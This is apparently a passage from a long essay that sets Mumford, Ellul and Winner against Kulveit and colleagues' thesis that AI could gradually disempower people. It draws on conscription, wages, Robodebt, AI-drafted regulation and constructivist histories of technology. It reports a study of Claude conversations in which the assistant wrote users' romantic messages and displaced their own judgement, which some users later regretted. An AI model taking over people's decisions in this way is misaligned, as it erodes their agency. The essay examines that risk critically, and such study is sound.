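The disagreement is clearest over conscription. Mumford regarded it as the return of the pharaohs' forced labour, and wrote in the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine* that government by "consensus" had only made the ruler's power more absolute. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states extended political rights partly because they needed motivated mass armies. Mumford saw participation as the way people come under control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think it also gives people leverage, because they can refuse to take part.

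The two descriptions can both be true of one army. Conscription lets a government demand more of its people, but it also gives the government more to lose if they refuse. Their leverage depends on whether they can refuse together. A pharaoh could kill one worker who refused, but he could not have built a pyramid if the whole gang had walked away. Both descriptions can also be true of schools. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support their view that governments provide education because they depend on their citizens. Her own argument is closer to Ellul's, since she holds that states often built mass primary schooling to teach obedience after outbreaks of internal violence. A government that needs people has reason both to serve them and to train them to be content with less, so implicit alignment protects them less than the coffee example suggests.

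Rulers only need to bribe people who could otherwise cause trouble, so the goods that Mumford distrusted as a bribe are also evidence that the people who received them still had bargaining power.

Mumford saw that this power might not last. In his 1964 essay, he writes that automation has overcome the system's most serious weakness, its dependence on "resistant, sometimes actively disobedient servomechanisms", by which he means people who still have purposes of their own. This anticipates what Kulveit and colleagues say about soldiers and officials. In both accounts, machines replace people who could refuse, and the result is a system of control that its subjects can no longer stop. Mumford does not extend the point to wages or taxes.

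Mumford did not hold this view consistently either. Two years later, in *The First Megamachine*, he wrote that automated factories merely conceal the human components "essential even to automation". By 1970, as Loeb shows with passages from the second volume, *The Pentagon of Power*, he was again describing a new megamachine that steadily eliminated its human parts, with a central computer in place of the divine king. If people had become superfluous, it is hard to see why anyone should go on bribing them, and the 1964 essay gives no reason. People might still matter as buyers, but then someone would have to supply the money they spend, and Kulveit and colleagues take seriously the possibility that those payments would stop.

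### Who expected machines to replace people

Histories of this idea often begin with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). The inhabitants of an imaginary country have destroyed most of their machinery after reading a treatise which argues that machines are evolving much faster than people and will come to stand above them as people stand above horses and dogs. Mumford mentions the novel as an example of a drastic remedy. The treatise predicts that machines will treat people fairly kindly rather than replace them, because they will need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. This is a satirical version of implicit alignment, in which people are well-kept domestic animals rather than citizens. Butler described how being needed would protect people, but not how they might lose that protection.

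Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, did describe that loss for workers. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour. He argued that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept the conditions of slaves, and he expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke. Two years earlier, in *Cybernetics*, he had warned that an average person might have nothing left to sell that anyone would pay for. He identified the right mechanism, competition on price, and the condition that machines must be able to do the job for less than a person can live on. But he was mainly concerned with joblessness and poverty, and did not develop the argument that a government has less reason to listen to its citizens when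 it no longer taxes their work.

Mass unemployment on that scale did not follow in the next decades, so anyone who revives Wiener's argument has to explain why AI should be different. Kulveit and colleagues summarise an explanation that the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz offered in 2018. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to more complex ones. People still had to decide what a calculator should calculate, for example. AI could take over that judgement too, along with the new jobs to which displaced workers would otherwise move. The argument depends on AI being able to do those new jobs. If AI remains worse or more expensive than people at some large class of work, displaced workers can keep moving into it as they did before.

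Kulveit and colleagues add two reasons why replacement might lead to more replacement. Employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, while using AI brings few comparable costs. And if young people and companies expect AI to take over a skill, they will invest less in learning or teaching it, which leaves people worse at the work and makes AI look better by comparison.

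Current employment figures can't show whether this will happen. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, based on simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for some time as AI takes over tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. Rising wages in the 2020s would be consistent with a later collapse or with none. Job losses in one exposed occupation would also be inconclusive, because workers have lost particular occupations to machines many times and found others. It would be stronger evidence if displaced workers could find no new kind of work for which employers preferred people.

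### Handing over decisions

People can also hand decisions to AI while keeping their jobs, and there is now direct evidence of this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four researchers looked for three ways a conversation might disempower someone: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements with the AI's, or taking over actions that ought to express their values.

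One AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three. For actions, a severe case was a user who handed over many decisions in several areas of life. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the boundary between moderate and severe is not very precise.

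Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

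Most of these figures measure potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or does afterwards. But some users came back and described what had happened. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner or prospect, and Claude supplied complete messages, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it and said the words were not their own. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually acted against their values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, about 1 in 5,600. They think this is probably a minimum, since many people would never return to report a regret.

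Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common, especially after May 2025, though a change in who gave feedback could explain part of the rise. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with these risks more often than to the average conversation. Mumford would have recognised the pattern, since people seem to be giving up some of their own judgement for something they enjoy. But the ratings are immediate reactions, and the researchers note that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

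This evidence bears more on Ellul's concern than on the loss of bargaining power. A man who lets Claude write his love letters may still have a job his employer needs him to do, and he still has a vote. Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two problems could combine. Before people compete with AI systems that work alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If the teams in which people hand over the most judgement are also the most productive, they will win the work, and the results will reflect human values less, even though a person is still officially doing the work. For a while, then, people could be adapted parts, as Ellul feared, in organisations that are learning to operate without them. The study measured neither the productivity of such teams nor the values in what they produce, so this remains a hypothesis.

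### Whether ownership, votes or redistribution could take the place of work

The most natural reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that work is only one source of influence. Landowners ran much of Europe for centuries while doing little work, and shareholders today can dismiss a chief executive without ever having worked for the company. If people owned the AI systems and the companies that used them, they could live on the profits and decide what the economy produced.

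This could still end in relative disempowerment because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise. Owners could hand over the work and keep control, just as an owner who gives a competent manager wide discretion can still dismiss him. But they would lose control if they could no longer tell good management from bad, or if competitors who supervised less always won. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it. Europe's landowners had armed men and a large say in government, whereas a small shareholder has a legal claim that a government could cancel. Most people also own too few shares to live on, so even secure property rights would protect only a minority unless ownership first became more widespread.

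Korinek and Stiglitz argued that under plausible conditions a government could solve the income problem by taxing the gains from AI and compensating the workers who lost by it. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on government payments, which a government funded by AI profits could cut without losing any revenue.

Alaska offers a small-scale test, because it has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto, which showed residents that they had no firm right to the payment. But they could still vote, and the dividend became a central issue in the next election for governor, whose winner had promised larger payments. Votes therefore gave residents some influence over money they had not earned, although Alaska's government still depended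 on people to staff its offices and run most of its economy.

Retired people are an even stronger example of votes preserving influence. Many live largely on public pensions, yet politicians are notoriously afraid to offend them. That counts against any claim that people lose political influence as soon as nobody needs their labour. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and in states whose officials and soldiers are people with parents. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue in form after those supports have gone, while governments find it easier to ignore the results or take back civil liberties. Votes might keep their force even then, since many people had little economic power when they gained the vote. But no country has yet held elections while relying on its voters for neither tax revenue nor policing.

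All three replacements for work would be easier to secure while workers can still strike. Employers and governments then have a reason to negotiate if workers demand shares in the companies automating their jobs, or constitutional protection for a basic income. After their labour has lost its value, workers would have much less to offer in return for the same things.

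## Complexity, interdependence and the loss of political control

For shares, dividends and constitutional guarantees to protect people who no longer work, governments would have to enforce them and voters would still have to be able to steer governments. Ellul (1965) doubted that voters could do this even in the 1960s, when every government needed its citizens' labour. He argued in *L'illusion politique* (*The Political Illusion*) that elections, parliaments and ministers survived while the power to decide passed to experts and offices that voters could not reach. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in states that rely on AI. Politicians would still make decisions in name, but would turn to AI systems to find out which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is.

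### Ministers who cannot choose

Ellul thought a political decision requires a real choice between several workable courses and must last long enough to shape the future. A defeated country that accepts its conqueror's terms, as Poland had to in 1940, has made no political decision. He thought modern governments were losing both the choice and the ability to shape the future, and that on serious matters they mostly made "pseudo-decisions".

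In Ellul's account, technicians define the problem and work out the options before the minister sees a file, and other technicians carry out whichever option he picks. If his advisers disagree, he can't judge between them, so he asks another technician. Because voters judge him by results, he has no acceptable reason to reject the option his advisers call the most efficient. *Jacques Ellul on politics in the age of advanced technology*, from Truth and Power, quotes a passage on economic policy in *The Technological Society* where Ellul calls the decisions of voters, and even of the people they elect, "oversimplified, incoherent, technically inadmissible".

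Once work on a technical project has begun, later governments inherit it. Ellul's example is the uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in southern France. Work started in 1955, and successive governments continued it until 1958. In 1962, when it was too late to matter, politicians from those governments attacked the plant as militarist. President Jacques Chirac ended military enrichment there in 1996, but by then France had all the enriched uranium it needed for its weapons, so his decision is weak evidence against Ellul.

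Carrying out a decision also involves thousands of smaller ones. In Ellul's view, the Évian accords, which ended the Algerian war in 1962, meant little until officials had interpreted them. A minister signs several hundred documents a day and can't read them, yet parliament and the public hold him responsible, so Ellul calls him a kind of scapegoat. He estimated that French officials took ten or twenty thousand small decisions a day against which people had no real recourse. People could appeal, but he thought 99 per cent lacked the means to do so, and a favourable ruling two or three years later could not undo the harm. He expected no more from auditors, since the ministries carried on as before when France's national audit office published scandals.

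The sociologist Michel Crozier had argued that experts hold power only while a field is uncertain, because other people can apply their knowledge once it has been turned into rules. Ellul replied that the experts stay on as permanent staff, as economic forecasters had done when they became planners. Other critics said that parliament could choose the ends and leave the means to technicians. Ellul answered that nobody could now reverse the main ends, such as rapid growth, and that technicians determined which other ends were possible and in what order they could be pursued.

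The second answer goes too far, since people may agree on growth because they want it. Ellul also discusses questions on which experts could offer little help, such as Algerian independence, where he says politicians were unable to decide and events forced the outcome. If decisions are forced both with and without expert advice, it is hard to imagine one that he would accept as free. He says that he is describing a trend and that independent political decisions still occur, but he offers no way to count them.

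### Complexity and the technological imperative

In *Radical Upheavals in the Sixties and Since*, Winner (2016) used Ellul's book to look back on his radicalisation in Berkeley. In *Autonomous Technology* he had tried to explain how people could lose control without anybody seizing it. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he suggests asking "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?" This fits his claim that anyone in control would have to take much the same steps.

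Winner first argues that researchers add to knowledge much faster than anyone can learn it, so each person understands a shrinking share. He uses "manifest complexity" to mean a web of connections that people encounter every day but nobody can grasp as a whole, and "concealed complexity" to mean such connections once engineers have packed them into electronics. For example, clerks who arranged a journey by letter and telephone had to attend to every connection, whereas a reservation computer handles them out of sight.

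Winner considers the argument that people who can use a tap without understanding plumbing are free to do other things. He answers that people who only use a system have no influence on its design, though residents who know nothing about plumbing can still elect a council that employs inspectors. His better point is that specialists are just as ignorant outside their own fields, so nobody can inspect the whole. He looked for a remedy in systems theory and 1970s artificial intelligence, but concluded that neither gave anyone an overview. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had hoped that general systems theory would reunite the sciences, but later complained that it had become one more specialty.

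The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought nobody needed an overview. He argued that governments change policy in small steps and that each agency defends values the others neglect, so bargaining between them corrects mistakes no planner could have foreseen. Winner objected that this was an elaborate justification for ignoring the public as a whole. But Lindblom described much of ordinary democratic government, and his account includes a testable condition. For every interest a policy damages, some organisation must notice the damage and be strong enough to object.

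Winner's other idea, the technological imperative, helps explain why people keep extending systems they don't understand. He defines it as the idea that "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". That is, people who choose a machine must also supply whatever it needs, as a car needs roads and fuel. This may include a resource that nobody had thought of as scarce. Hearts, for example, were not in short supply until surgeons could transplant them. Sometimes the restructuring comes first, as when a poorer country studies what modern industry needs and reorganises its institutions before the factories arrive.

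This necessity lasts only as long as people want the result and keep to the means they chose. But they often discover some of the requirements only after they commit, when their comfort or survival may depend on the system. They can also mistake a political choice for a technical requirement. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, gives the example of "agribusiness", a word that powerful Americans used in the mid-twentieth century to make centralised industrial farming look inevitable. Dotson describes a vicious circle in which people who believe nobody can steer technology stop trying, and technology then shapes society much as they expected.

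### Governments that run on AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would have good reasons to automate their offices. AI systems could work without breaks, apply rules consistently and eventually cost less than officials. As long as somebody controlled them, they would not take bribes or build up power of their own. Citizens might see less crime and better public services. But they would find it harder to learn the reasons for an office's decision, and a review board might need further AI systems to check the first ones. If AI also drafted and interpreted the law, people might be unable to follow it without AI's help. In the extreme case, governments would treat human judgement as a source of error and design their procedures to avoid it.

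Ellul anticipated part of this. His minister, too, decides in name only because he depends on advice he can't check. Winner's concealed complexity is a more general version of the point about law. The difference is that Ellul's technicians and clerks, who gave the advice and carried out the orders, were people. They could leak a document, bend a rule or testify against a minister. Ellul knew that officials had their own values and rivalries, but dismissed these as secondary to the workings of the bureaucracy. For Kulveit and colleagues, officials' discretion matters for the same reason as soldiers' ability to refuse an order.

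### How damage in one system can block repairs in another

Lindblom's competing agencies protect people only if they don't all fail together. Kulveit and colleagues expect misalignment to spread between the economy, culture and the state. They give the example of tobacco companies, which used their money for decades to influence both policy and public opinion.

A hypothetical example illustrates the feedback loop in this argument. Suppose the law requires insurers to have a person review every claim they refuse. The insurers automate the rest of their work, so these reviews become their largest labor cost. They spend part of the savings on advertisements that portray human reviewers as slow and biased, and give customers an AI assistant that settles small claims in seconds. After a few years, most customers regard human review as a nuisance, and politicians win no votes by defending it. The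 legislature repeals the rule, partly on the advice of experts paid by the insurers. The insurers then dismiss their reviewers and have more money for the next campaign. If customers later suspect that refusals are unfair, few people will still know how to review a claim.

Any of these steps could fail. Lawyers who earn fees from disputed claims might campaign for the rule, or a scandal might change customers' minds. The tobacco companies eventually lost, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from over 40 per cent in the mid-1960s to about 11 per cent. Doctors, public health officials and state governments had their own evidence and funding, so the companies could delay them but not silence them all. Kulveit and colleagues fear a loop that would continue only if such outsiders weakened too, and their critics say they overlook the forces that would counter it.

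Fixing one problem can also create another. If a government regulated AI-generated media to protect citizens from manipulation, it would gain power over what they heard about the government. Giving voters more direct power instead would increase what others could gain by manipulating them.

The power companies Winner described had also worked to influence markets, regulators and what customers wanted. But he did not argue that success in one area would help them succeed in the next until no outsider could correct the result.

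### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic and no AI, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a government automating decisions about its citizens. People on benefits had to report their earnings every two weeks, and their benefit fell as their earnings rose. The tax office held only the totals that employers reported for longer periods, often a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of figures by computer. If they differed and the recipient didn't provide proof of the true amounts, the department spread the total evenly over the period and treated the average as the person's actual fortnightly earnings.

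Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no earnings and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (the real rates were more complicated), someone earning A$1,000 is entitled to only A$50. The department would therefore bill her A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

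Officials had used averages before, but they had usually checked pay records with employers as well. The new scheme left that work to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from several years earlier. Because its staff had so little left to do, the department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

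In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and said no change in the law was necessary. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that an average alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department neither appealed nor changed its method, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, also investigated in 2017, but officials misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal advice. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that the method was unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft.

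The courts also nearly missed their chance to rule on the method. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero before a judge could do so. Deanna Amato's case lasted longer, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for her debt. The government stopped relying on averages alone that month, announced refunds in 2020 and settled a class action. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. It also referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

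Several parts of this story fit the older thesis. The letters came from no identifiable official and explained little, and for many people the court's ruling came too late, as Ellul had expected of such rulings. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. Winner's technological imperative also fits, because the computer needed fortnightly earnings figures that the government did not have, and the department changed its procedure to suit the computer by making recipients supply the figures.

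Other parts contradict it. People without expert training can see that a yearly total doesn't show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Ellul's politicians approve what experts tell them is necessary, but here ministers and senior officials who wanted budget savings went ahead despite objections from legal experts. The scheme was also inefficient. The Royal Commission estimated that it saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million. The decisions could also be traced to particular people. The commission named many of them, and a separate inquiry later found that twelve current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct.

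Ellul did allow for resistance. A passage from *The Political Illusion*, reprinted in The Ellul Forum (2006), calls for associations "totally independent of the state, yet capable of opposing it", which would refuse even the state's gifts. But both Masterton and Amato had lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid, which the state and federal governments fund, so the federal government helped pay for the case that ended its scheme.

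### AI in public decisions since 2025

Governments have since begun to use AI for work that calls for more judgement than calculating an average. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a tool that an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency had built to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool used a language model to mark more than 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation. The tool processed only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued roughly 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts. The department said its staff had reviewed the contracts, and the engineer said nobody should simply follow the tool's output. This human check depended on the reviewers having enough time and knowledge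 to catch the tool's errors.

In the second case, which ProPublica reported in January 2026, the US Department of Transportation planned to draft federal regulations with Gemini, Google's AI model. The department's general counsel told colleagues that the rules only had to be good enough, and officials hoped to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, but American law still generally requires a department to publish a proposed rule, answer significant comments and defend its reasons if somebody sues.

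### Whether the old safeguards are enough

Dependence on experts is much older than AI. The German sociologist Max Weber wrote about a century ago that a minister facing trained officials is like an amateur facing professionals. Democracies have since found ways to use experts without always obeying them, and these don't require the overview that Winner was looking for. A judge can ask what evidence supports one debt without understanding the whole welfare system. Auditors can compare a programme's promised savings with its real ones, and a party that distrusts the government's expert can hire another. Legislatures have also paid for independent technology assessment.

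Robodebt supports this objection, but it also shows how slow the safeguards can be. The department kept claiming debts for the two years and eight months between Carney's first ruling in March 2017 and the government's retreat in November 2019. That delay affected hundreds of thousands of people, whereas it might have affected only a few thousand when officials checked cases by hand.

Opposing experts are useful only if they are independent of each other. If a ministry, its auditor and a claimant's lawyer all relied on the same AI model, they could share its mistakes and take their agreement as confirmation. But AI could also make independent advice much cheaper. Few people who received a Robodebt letter had a lawyer to tell them that an average did not prove a debt. A competent AI assistant could have told them the day the letter arrived and helped them appeal.

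Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. That would be a weak test, because most taxpayers have not understood tax law for generations and have managed by using accountants. A more useful measure would be how long an agency keeps using a method after tribunals start ruling against it, and whether that delay grows as the agency and the tribunals automate their work.

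## The constructivist objection that technologies are chosen

The Royal Commission on Robodebt named people who had kept the scheme going and could have stopped it. During the 1980s, many scholars in science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people make, use and govern science and technology, came to believe that technologies in general also depend on people's choices. When they examined the origins of particular machines, they kept finding people who disagreed about each machine's purpose and chose between several possible designs. Their approach, social constructivism, explains technologies by the choices and interpretations of social groups. As it came to dominate STS, the thesis that technology follows its own course lost support in the field, and "technological determinism" became mainly a term of criticism.

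### How the bicycle got its shape

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, took their method from sociologists of science, who had adopted the rule that true and false beliefs need the same kind of explanation. For example, physicists accepted X-rays but rejected N-rays, a form of radiation that a French physicist thought he had discovered in 1903. A sociologist who follows the rule has to explain both verdicts by how the physicists argued and persuaded one another, and can't just answer that X-rays exist. Pinch and Bijker applied the rule to machines, arguing that a historian can't explain a machine's success by saying that it worked better than its rivals, because people first had to agree on what it should do.

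The constructivist view that technologies are chosen conflicts with Ellul's automatism, his claim that people have no choice left once they have calculated which method is most efficient. A calculation can rank methods only after somebody has decided what to measure.

Pinch and Bijker's technological example is the bicycle. Their method begins with the relevant social groups, each made up of people who attach the same meaning to the machine. For the high-wheeled Ordinary of the 1870s, or penny-farthing, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists bicycle producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling. The machine meant different things to these groups, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretive flexibility. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen, 1993) summarizes the Ordinary as a macho machine to some people and a dangerous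 one to others.

The groups therefore wanted different improvements. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a wheel 1.5 metres across carried the rider about 4.7 metres per turn of the pedals, while a one-metre wheel carried the rider only about 3.1 metres. Riders who wanted speed asked for the biggest wheel their legs could reach. People who feared a fall over the handlebars wanted a smaller wheel or a seat further back.

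The argument ends in what Pinch and Bijker call closure, when the groups settle on one design and one meaning. *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes, describes two ways this can happen. Manufacturers can announce that they have solved the problem, as some did by advertising how safe their new models were. Or people can accept a design as the answer to a different problem. Dunlop offered his air tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and racing cyclists didn't mind vibration. But the air tyre also turned out to be faster, which won over riders who had no interest in comfort. By the end of the 1890s people took it for granted that a bicycle had low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

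Nobody in 1880 could have calculated this result, because the groups did not yet agree on what they wanted from a bicycle. Still, the last step looks much like automatism, since once racing cyclists judged tyres by speed, anyone who kept solid tyres would lose.

Even an agreed measure does not always decide which design wins. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure broke the record for the distance ridden in an hour on a recumbent, a bicycle whose rider leans back with the pedals in front. The next year the sport's governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale, excluded such machines from its races and records. Ahmed and colleagues (2014) use the recumbent to study how a "super actor", as they call it, can shut down the argument over what a machine means. The faster design lost because one organisation could define what counted as a bicycle and also controlled the official races, so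 no racer could gain much by ignoring its decision.

### Two ways to automate a lathe

The case of automated machine tools is better evidence about motives, because some of the engineers explained theirs. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) studied how American companies automated the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts. Skilled machinists had controlled these tools by hand, mostly to make small batches of many different parts. Automating the tools therefore required a way to give them new instructions for each job.

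General Electric, a machine-tool company called Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed the first workable method, record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them to make more. Numerical control followed a few years later. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, had the idea, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first machine in 1952. Programmers work from a drawing of the part, so no machinist has to make one first. They turn the part's shape into a mathematical description, then into a path for the cutting tool, and finally into hundreds or thousands of coded commands.

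According to Noble, both methods could produce parts accurate to a thousandth of an inch. Record-playback also needed no programmers or computers, which should have suited small firms. But the US Air Force paid for numerical control. The military spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959, and until 1953 only one machine-tool builder, Giddings and Lewis, invested its own money in it. In 1955 supporters of numerical control persuaded the Air Force to order the machines for its stockpile, although the only complete one was in the MIT laboratory. The Air Force then paid for more than 100 of them in its contractors' factories. It also pushed the industry to adopt APT, a programming language that could handle the most complicated shapes but required large computers and highly trained programmers. Noble argues that this delayed simpler languages for a decade and put numerical control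 out of reach of most small metalworking firms.

Noble conceded that record-playback could not make some of the complex aircraft parts that the Air Force wanted, so for those parts companies did not have two workable designs to choose between. Numerical control also promised larger savings on labour and on the jigs and templates that guided older machines. But he did not think these reasons explained why companies dropped record-playback even for simpler work. Machinists had long used their control over the machines to limit how fast they worked, and managers had been trying to stop them since Frederick Taylor's time. General Electric began its project soon after the 1946 strike, the biggest in its history, and kept it secret. Parsons did not tell the union in his factory about his invention either.

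People who saw demonstrations of record-playback noticed that it left the machinist in charge. One of them asked for a machine that would follow management's instructions rather than copy a worker's movements. A consulting engineer who had worked on both methods told Noble that numerical control gave management firm control of the process, and asked why management shouldn't have it. Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why machine operators couldn't write their own programs, since much of the work was simple. They gave several technical reasons, and he answered each in turn until one manager admitted that they didn't want the operators to do it.

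These interviews took place long after the decisions, and a few frank remarks can't show how much control mattered to every buyer. But a 1968 British study that Noble cites supports his account of the effects. It found six record-playback machines in use, and the machinists there had kept their old pay scale and their control over the work.

Noble later expanded his study into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984), which had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. Kuttner, who ran a company that supplied machine shops, and James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, exchanged letters about it in the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner wrote that the aerospace plants in Noble's account held fewer than 10 per cent of the numerically controlled machines in use, and that in small shops the new machines required more skill. Fallows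 praised the book's history of the machines but doubted its suggestion that automation almost inevitably takes skill away from workers.

Kuttner's observation weakens Noble's claim about who benefited, but not Noble's argument against determinism, since the same machine apparently had opposite effects in different workplaces. Noble held that these effects depend on the relative strength of workers and managers. He describes a factory where, for a few years, operators worked without foremen or a time clock, scheduled their own parts and learned some programming. Morale improved and they scrapped fewer parts. Management ended the experiment after the union asked to extend it.

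The case also supports part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A machinist who has to make the first part can refuse or work slowly, and the managers in Noble's account preferred a machine that did not give him this power. Competition did not force this choice, since the Air Force was paying and its contractors had less reason than most companies to keep costs down. Managers may therefore want to depend less on their workers even when no rival threatens them. If so, limiting competition would not be enough to keep people necessary.

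### Is autonomy an illusion of distance?

Constructivists concluded from cases like these that historians find choices whenever they study a technology closely, so technology must look autonomous only to people who haven't studied it closely. The criticism fits Ellul well, because he wrote about technique as a whole and seldom followed one machine from its inventor to its users.

Dafoe (2015) measured how widespread the hostility had become in *On Technological Determinism*. He searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" and took the 20 highest-ranked articles from each of three leading journals: *Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*. Of these 60 articles, 25 explicitly judged technological determinism, and 19 of those (76 per cent) were critical. Since critics use the phrase more than anyone else, searching for it tends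 to find critics. The count is therefore good evidence of what the phrase had come to mean in STS, but weaker evidence that most scholars in the field had examined the thesis and rejected it.

Scholars may also disagree because they work at different scales. Misa (1988), a historian of technology, reviewed about ten years of writing by historians, philosophers and sociologists, and found that their conclusions depended on scale. Those who affirmed determinism studied whole industries or societies, and those who denied it studied particular workplaces or inventions. Business historians, for example, thought technology had determined the structure of modern companies, while labour historians described workers who had weakened, changed or rejected the machines their managers introduced. Misa concluded that a causal role for "the Machine" was not possible in a small-scale study.

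This finding undermines both sides. Ellul may have missed the choices because he studied technology at too large a scale, but a historian who spends years in one company's archive can just as easily miss the pattern. The documents there record individual decisions and can't show whether thousands of other companies made the same ones. Drivers who each choose to take the car can still create a traffic jam together. Dafoe later argued that both kinds of study can be right at their own scale, and that competition connects them.

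The famous cases also don't establish the general conclusion that societies choose their technologies. Cyclists chose between kinds of bicycle, and General Electric's customers chose between two ways of automating a machine tool, which mattered a great deal to the machinists. But a society that can choose how to automate may still be unable to choose whether to automate. To show that it can, historians would need cases in which people turned down a useful technology without serious loss.

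### What the case studies left out

Winner was one of the writers constructivists had put out of fashion. In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993), he complained that constructivists explained how technologies arise but showed almost no interest in what happened afterwards. A study can explain how the safety bicycle won out over other designs without asking how it affected people's sense of themselves, their communities or the distribution of power. He also objected to the idea of relevant social groups, because researchers might overlook people who had no say in a design but had to live with it.

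The machine tools show how easily this could happen. According to the *Heuristics* chapter, a group is relevant if its members explicitly attach a meaning to the machine. Machinists at General Electric could not do that while the company kept the project secret, so a researcher who followed the definition strictly might have left them out of the early history. Noble included them because he began by asking who would gain control of the work and who would lose it. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, discuss Winner's related charge that the method treats groups as equals. They accept the method's starting point, that almost any artefact could have been designed differently, but researchers can learn little from this about whose preferences will prevail.

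Aibar, in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, defended the constructivists against the charge of political indifference. He argued that people who think efficiency depends on goals can still prefer one technology to another, but they must name the goal it serves rather than appeal to purely technical reasons. This is a fair answer, and it would have helped the machinists, whose managers had presented a decision about control as a technical one. But it does not answer the complaint about consequences. Groups may choose freely between designs and still want things because of earlier technologies. Racing cyclists, for example, wanted speed partly because bicycles had already created a sport. This is Winner's point about reverse adaptation, and a study that starts with what each group wants will miss it.

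In *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism* (2008), Sally Wyatt gave another reason to keep studying determinism. She argued that managers, politicians and ordinary users believed it and acted on it even though STS scholars refuted it, so anyone explaining their behaviour had to take the belief seriously. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, notes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, especially when they talk about revolutions in military affairs. The vicious circle that Dotson describes starts from the same belief.

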